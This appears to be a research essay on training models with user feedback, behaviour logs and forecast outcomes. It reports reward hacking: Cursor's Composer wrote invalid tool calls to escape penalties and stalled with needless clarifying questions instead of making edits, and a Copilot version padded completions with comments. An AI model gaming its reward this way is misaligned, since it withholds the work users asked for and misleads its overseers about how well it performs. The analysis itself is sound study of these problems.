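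Interconnects (2025) suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. If so, having someone else rate the answer should help. Nie and colleagues partly did this, since some of their annotators judged conversations they had not taken part in. But an outside rater may not know what the user needed, which is one of the main reasons to ask users.

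Users heart only one message in a thousand, so hearts may also represent a narrow group. At Meta, they clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. When someone asks a factual question, gets a good answer and leaves without hearting it, the answer counts as a negative example. The simulated therapy experiments showed that a small minority of users can teach a policy how to treat people like them. With hearts, a small group's taste in tone could also spread to everyone else.

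### Short trials and long-term welfare

Company reports describe behaviour that simulations can only approximate, and on a far larger scale. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. But these reports are as selective as those on coding exploits, and they often leave out figures that would help readers judge the results. Meta's graph of the ten versions, for example, shows the correlation without the underlying numbers. OpenAI explained its failure after users had noticed it, and might never have published an account of a slower change in the model's manner.

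The outcomes in these reports are also mostly short-term. CharacterFlywheel's trials measured engagement for a week, which cannot distinguish enjoyment from dependence. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they are linked to retention, but did not report whether the policies that earned more hearts also kept more users. Retention data would still not show whether people were better off for returning.

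The difference could matter a great deal to vulnerable users. In October 2025, OpenAI said that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users each week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show how much chatbots contribute to such problems, which OpenAI considers an open question, because some of these people would have been ill anyway.

Researchers can measure wellbeing more directly. Studies by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI on emotional use of ChatGPT found that both the model's behaviour and the user's can influence social and emotional outcomes. To isolate the effect of the reward, a company could randomly assign consenting users to versions trained with and without reactions, then follow their wellbeing for several months. Meta's trial of three policies already had most of this design, but it counted heart reactions instead of measuring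 wellbeing.

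## Reports from products trained on behaviour logs

Only about one chatbot message in a thousand gets a heart reaction, but almost everything people do with a product can be recorded. Developers can train a new policy on a frozen log of how users responded to an earlier system, so that it learns without interacting with users. They can also use a live log, which grows during training as they repeatedly release the updated policy and record how people respond.

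A policy cannot use flattery to change responses already recorded in a frozen log. But training can shift the policy towards actions that the log barely covers, so there is little evidence of how users would respond to them. Live logs stay up to date, but the policy's own behaviour determines what they record.

### Judging a new policy by an old log

Let μ be the policy that was running when the developer collected the log, and π the new policy. Each of the n entries contains a situation x, the action a that μ took, and the reward r that followed. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, start from a standard estimate of the average reward that π would have earned:

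$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here π(a|x) and μ(a|x) are the probabilities that the new and old policies take action a in situation x. If π would take an action twice as often as μ did, each record of that action counts double. The resulting inverse-propensity estimate is correct on average as long as μ has some chance of taking every action that π might take.

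A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose a code editor suggests rewriting the whole function once in 1,000 times and otherwise suggests a single line. Users accept 30 percent of the lines and 20 percent of the rewrites. A new policy that offered each half the time would have a true acceptance rate of 25 percent. In the estimate, each logged line has a weight of about 0.5 and each rewrite a weight of 500. A log of 1,000 suggestions contains about one rewrite. If the user rejected it, the estimate for the new policy is 15 percent, and if the user accepted it, 65 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the old policy.

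Training that maximises this estimate will favour policies that benefit from such accidents. The usual remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 10, the accepted rewrite adds 1 percentage point instead of 50, so the estimate is 15 or 16 percent, which is stable but too low. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) notes that the capped estimate is least reliable for actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one, which are the ones a developer most wants to evaluate.

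*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises live experiments on YouTube that Chen and colleagues published in 2019. Raising the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52 percent. Weighting the logged examples in the standard way increased the number of videos viewed but not viewing time, while a version adapted to recommending several videos at once increased viewing time by 0.85 percent. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a recommender trained without any weights was better at reproducing the log's most rewarding actions but did worse on three estimates of the reward its own recommendations would earn.

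Weighting can't correct for actions that μ never took, however long the log is. The formula gives those actions a reward of zero, which a policy can exploit. Suppose a log contains only complaints, each with a reward of −1. A policy that avoids every action in the log scores zero, the best possible result, even though nobody knows how users would respond to its actions. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale the rewards so that zero is the worst possible value. They also subtract a penalty when an estimate varies a lot between entries, so that a policy gains less from a few heavily weighted entries.

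### Engineers' replies to a coding assistant

The Qwen Team used a fixed log of labelled exchanges between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. *The Verification Horizon* treats each engineer's reply as a verdict on the assistant's previous response. "No, revert it" is a rejection, while accepting the result and adding a new requirement implies approval.

The judge, a model called Qwen-Plus, labelled 535,737 rounds. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6 percent were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. The judge had to quote the words that supported each label and choose "neutral" when in doubt. Satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next task without comment, so the neutral rounds probably include a good deal of silent approval.

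The team then compared ways of using the labels. A model trained to imitate all the assistant's responses solved 54.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Giving slightly more weight to approved responses and slightly less to rejected ones added 1 point. The best method, which reached 59.8 percent, was a version of KTO, the algorithm that Williams and colleagues used with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It trains the model to make approved stretches of a conversation more likely and rejected ones less likely. On an internal benchmark, the switch from imitation to KTO raised the score from 14.8 to 28.1 percent.

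Leaving out the rejected responses altogether lowered the model's average over three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8 percent with plain imitation to 37.2 percent. A response that an engineer rejects can still contain plenty of sound code, and leaving it out removes those examples from training.

All three methods used the same conversations, so the gain from 54.2 to 59.8 percent comes from the labels and how the team used them. SWE-bench grades patches by running tests, so the gain also doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. This is good evidence that the engineers' replies contain useful information about code quality.

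It is much weaker evidence for the paper's claim that users are robust verifiers. The engineers were replying to responses an assistant had already written, so the policy in training could not influence them, and the optimisation pressure on their judgment was very low. The Qwen Team itself describes current uses of such feedback as "still largely passive and offline". The engineers were also professionals who could tell whether a fix worked, which many users of a coding assistant cannot do.

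### A new version every five hours

Cursor does put its models in front of users during training. It began with Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

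$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The model Cursor trained on a fuller version of this reward made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. At the same level of use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain came mainly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

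*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes live training of Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and checks the result on benchmarks before release. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Nearly all the training data is on-policy, meaning it comes from the version being trained, so π and μ in the formula above are almost the same, every weight is close to 1, and no single entry can dominate.

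In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Cursor gives no margins of error. Response times also fell by 10.3 percent, which may have pleased users regardless of code quality. Training also probably rewarded something close to kept edits, so the test is weak evidence of better quality, as was OpenAI's test of GPT-4o.

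Composer also learned two exploits. One involved tool calls, which Composer must write in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer began to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided any negative reward. Training did not need to reward invalid calls for this to happen. It made each failed attempt with a valid call less likely, and since the probabilities of all responses sum to one, the responses that were not penalized became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

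The other exploit was Composer putting off risky edits by asking needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many, and the share of responses that contained edits dropped steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

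In each case, the policy found a way to earn zero reward instead of risking a penalty. Tab's reward also allows this, but its developers wanted the model to stay silent when unsure, whereas a programmer who has asked Composer for an edit still needs one. The complaint-only log has the same flaw, since a policy scores best by avoiding everything the log records.

### Whether real users expose the exploits

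Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a policy more to exploit, since it can target every step from collecting data to computing the reward. But they argue that exploits are harder to get away with. In a simulation, a policy that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They say each attempted exploit therefore works like a bug report.

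The argument has some force, because nobody in a sandbox can complain about a pointless question. But it holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. In both of their examples, the reward did not. Needless questions protected Composer's reward however much they annoyed people, and Cursor caught them by watching the rate of edits. Developers can watch such figures in a sandbox too, as the Qwen Team did when it monitored training on test results.

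Live use provides more metrics to watch, and some users will report problems that nobody thought to measure. But users have to put up with an exploit until the company finds it. With a five-hour cycle, Cursor can release a repair or a new exploit equally quickly.

Users can also react only to what they notice in time, and Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Code that works on the first day but fails on an unusual order a month later therefore looks like a success in the log. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

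GitHub originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the rate at which programmers accepted suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a heavy focus on that rate can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then padded its completions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones. In the model it released, acceptance rose by 12 percent and retained characters by 20 percent.

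### A reward model against viewing time

The most direct comparison of a learned judge with a behaviour log comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou originally trained its recommender, OneRec, against a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an alternative based on how long users watched.

Raw viewing time favours long videos, so Kuaishou compares each viewing with the same user's history. Suppose someone watches a one-minute video for 40 seconds. The system computes how often that person watched other videos of about the same length for 40 seconds or less. Viewings that rank in the top quarter of a training batch by this share count as +1, those that ended in a "dislike" count as −1, and the system ignores the rest.

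Kuaishou tested three versions of the new recommender on its main app and on a lighter one, Kuaishou Lite. The table shows changes relative to the previous recommender.

| Measure | Reward model | User signals | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main app: time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Main app: watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Main app: comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
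| Lite: time in the app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Lite: watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Lite: comments | +11.284% | +3.958% | +7.002% |

All three versions had a new architecture, so the differences between columns are more informative than the gains themselves. User signals led slightly on time in the app, which Kuaishou considers its most important measure. On watch time they led on the main app and trailed on Lite. The reward model did far better on comments, and also on likes, follows and forwards. The paper attributes this pattern to the reward model combining several goals, while the user signals consist mainly of viewing time. It gives no margins of error, and a lead of 0.03 points in time spent is very small.

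The paper also states that rewards based on user feedback avoid reward hacking, but the trial doesn't test this. It didn't measure satisfaction separately from engagement for either policy, so the result shows only which reward increased which kind of engagement.

Another Kuaishou experiment shows the value of on-policy data. One policy learned only from responses to the older recommendation system. Another, trained on about the same number of examples, also learned from responses to OneRec's own recommendations. On the main app, the first policy increased watch time by 1.054 percent, but comments fell by 4.98 percent and videos viewed by 0.90 percent. The second increased watch time by only 0.648 percent, but comments rose by 6.39 percent and videos viewed by 0.72 percent.

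The large gain on the quantity closest to the reward, with losses elsewhere, is consistent with over-optimisation. Missing importance weights may have contributed. Kuaishou could not work out how likely the older system had been to show each video (μ), so it set that probability equal to the new policy's (π). The ratio π/μ is then always 1, which treats the older system's log as on-policy.

When Kuaishou sent all of a test group's traffic to the finished recommender, comments on the main app rose by 29 percent. Views of "cold-start" videos, new ones with little viewing history, fell by 44.7 percent on the main app and by 36.7 percent on Lite. The change in architecture may be partly responsible. But behaviour logs cover these videos least, and they can't show whether viewers miss new creators' work that they never see.

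In *OneSearch-V2*, Kuaishou's search team (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced a separate reward model with direct feedback from shoppers, combined with a score for how well each product matched the search. The score should stop the policy from earning reward by showing popular but irrelevant goods. Orders rose by 2.11 percent, and human evaluators rated the results 1.65 percent more relevant. The human ratings make the result more convincing than a rise in orders alone would, but the new system also interprets searches differently, so the change in reward may not explain all of the gains.

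### From clicks to watch time to surveys

Engagement gains cannot establish that a policy isn't hacking its reward, as YouTube's history shows. In 2011 its engineers told the recommendation algorithm to maximise clicks. Views surged, and the change looked successful until, according to Business Insider, the team found that people were clicking on attractive thumbnails and hopping from one video to the next instead of watching them.

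In 2012 YouTube switched to favouring videos that increased the time people spent watching. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, the company explained the change and said that some video makers were already making their videos shorter, to raise the proportion that people watched, or longer, to collect more minutes. YouTube said that neither approach would necessarily work. With a recommender, then, both the policy and the people who supply its content optimise the reward.

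In a later account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube says that views fell by 20 percent as soon as it factored in watch time. Anyone who still judged the system by views would have called the change a failure. A company that optimises for clicks and also measures success by clicks would mistake an exploit that earns clicks for an improvement.

Watch time has the same weakness. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube thought it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube disputes that such material is especially engaging, and says that watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months after it demoted salacious and tabloid content. But it acknowledges that people can regret what they watch. It now surveys viewers and counts watch time as "valued" only if they give the video four or five stars.

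Few viewers answer YouTube's surveys, so the company trained a model to predict everyone's ratings. It had been looking for a better behaviour log and ended up using a learned judge. YouTube checks the model against survey answers held out of training. If it keeps collecting answers about the videos it currently recommends, they could reveal whether the recommender has learned to exploit the model, which a fixed test set could not.

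*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) mathematically models users who choose things in the moment that they don't want on reflection. In the model, some changes to a platform raise both engagement and wellbeing, while others raise engagement but make users less happy. Suppose one feed gives a viewer 25 enjoyable minutes, and another gives 20 enjoyable minutes followed by 20 that the viewer regrets. The second feed scores higher on logged time, 40 minutes to 25. Engagement in the model can also rise steadily until users abruptly quit, so a week-long trial could end well before the damage appears.

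Using several behaviour measures helps, but they often give different results. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) reports a live test in which people watched 9.26 percent more videos per session and skipped 6.23 percent fewer, while total viewing time and likes hardly changed. The drop in skips and an 8.34 percent drop in dislikes suggest that the recommendations improved, but a developer who looked only at total time would have seen almost no effect. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) cites earlier work in which surveys revealed interests that watch time, likes and shares did not.

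### Forecasts of real events

Some rewards depend on events that neither the policy nor its users control. For example, a developer can ask a model how likely a candidate is to win an election, wait for the result, and reward the model for being close. Of the signals considered here, this is the hardest for a policy to influence. A famous forecaster might start a bank run by predicting one, but during training nobody outside the laboratory acts on the model's answers.

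A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is smallest when p equals q, so an honest forecast does best on average. If an event has a 60 percent chance, a forecast of 60 percent has an expected score of 0.24, and a forecast of 90 percent has an expected score of 0.33.

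*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on about 100,000 past questions, 90 percent of them synthetic, together with news articles published before each forecast. The best system, which combined seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. In simulated betting on Polymarket, a prediction market, it made a profit of $52, a 10 percent return.

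In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model with 35 billion parameters learned to search for evidence as well as to forecast. Its accuracy improved, and its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often events occur, fell by 31 percent. It also made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8. A model exploiting a judge that rewarded the appearance of effort would probably have made more searches.

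Even when nobody can influence an outcome, the training algorithm can turn it into a bad incentive. Suppose GRPO compares two forecasts, 60 and 90 percent, for an event with a 60 percent chance. If the event happens, the 90 percent forecast is closer, and if it doesn't, the 60 percent forecast is. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the closer forecast +1 and the other −1, however large the difference in their errors. The overconfident forecast is closer six times in ten, so its average advantage is +0.2, even though its expected Brier score is worse. Without the division, its average advantage would be slightly negative.

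Ranking forecasts has the same effect. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) had a model write several forecasts for each resolved Polymarket question and trained it to prefer whichever was closer to the outcome. If the answer was "no", 5 percent ranked above 10 percent. The ranking ignores the size of the error and so favours extreme forecasts. The model still forecast separate test questions better after training, so any harm was smaller than the benefit.

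A model that can search the web also has a simpler exploit: looking up what happened. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) prevents this by using 680 questions whose answers became known only after reinforcement learning had finished. But those answers couldn't supply a reward during training either, and the method uses rubrics at that stage. A developer could instead store the forecasts and update the model after the events happen. By then, other training may have changed the policy, and the stored forecasts would be another frozen log.
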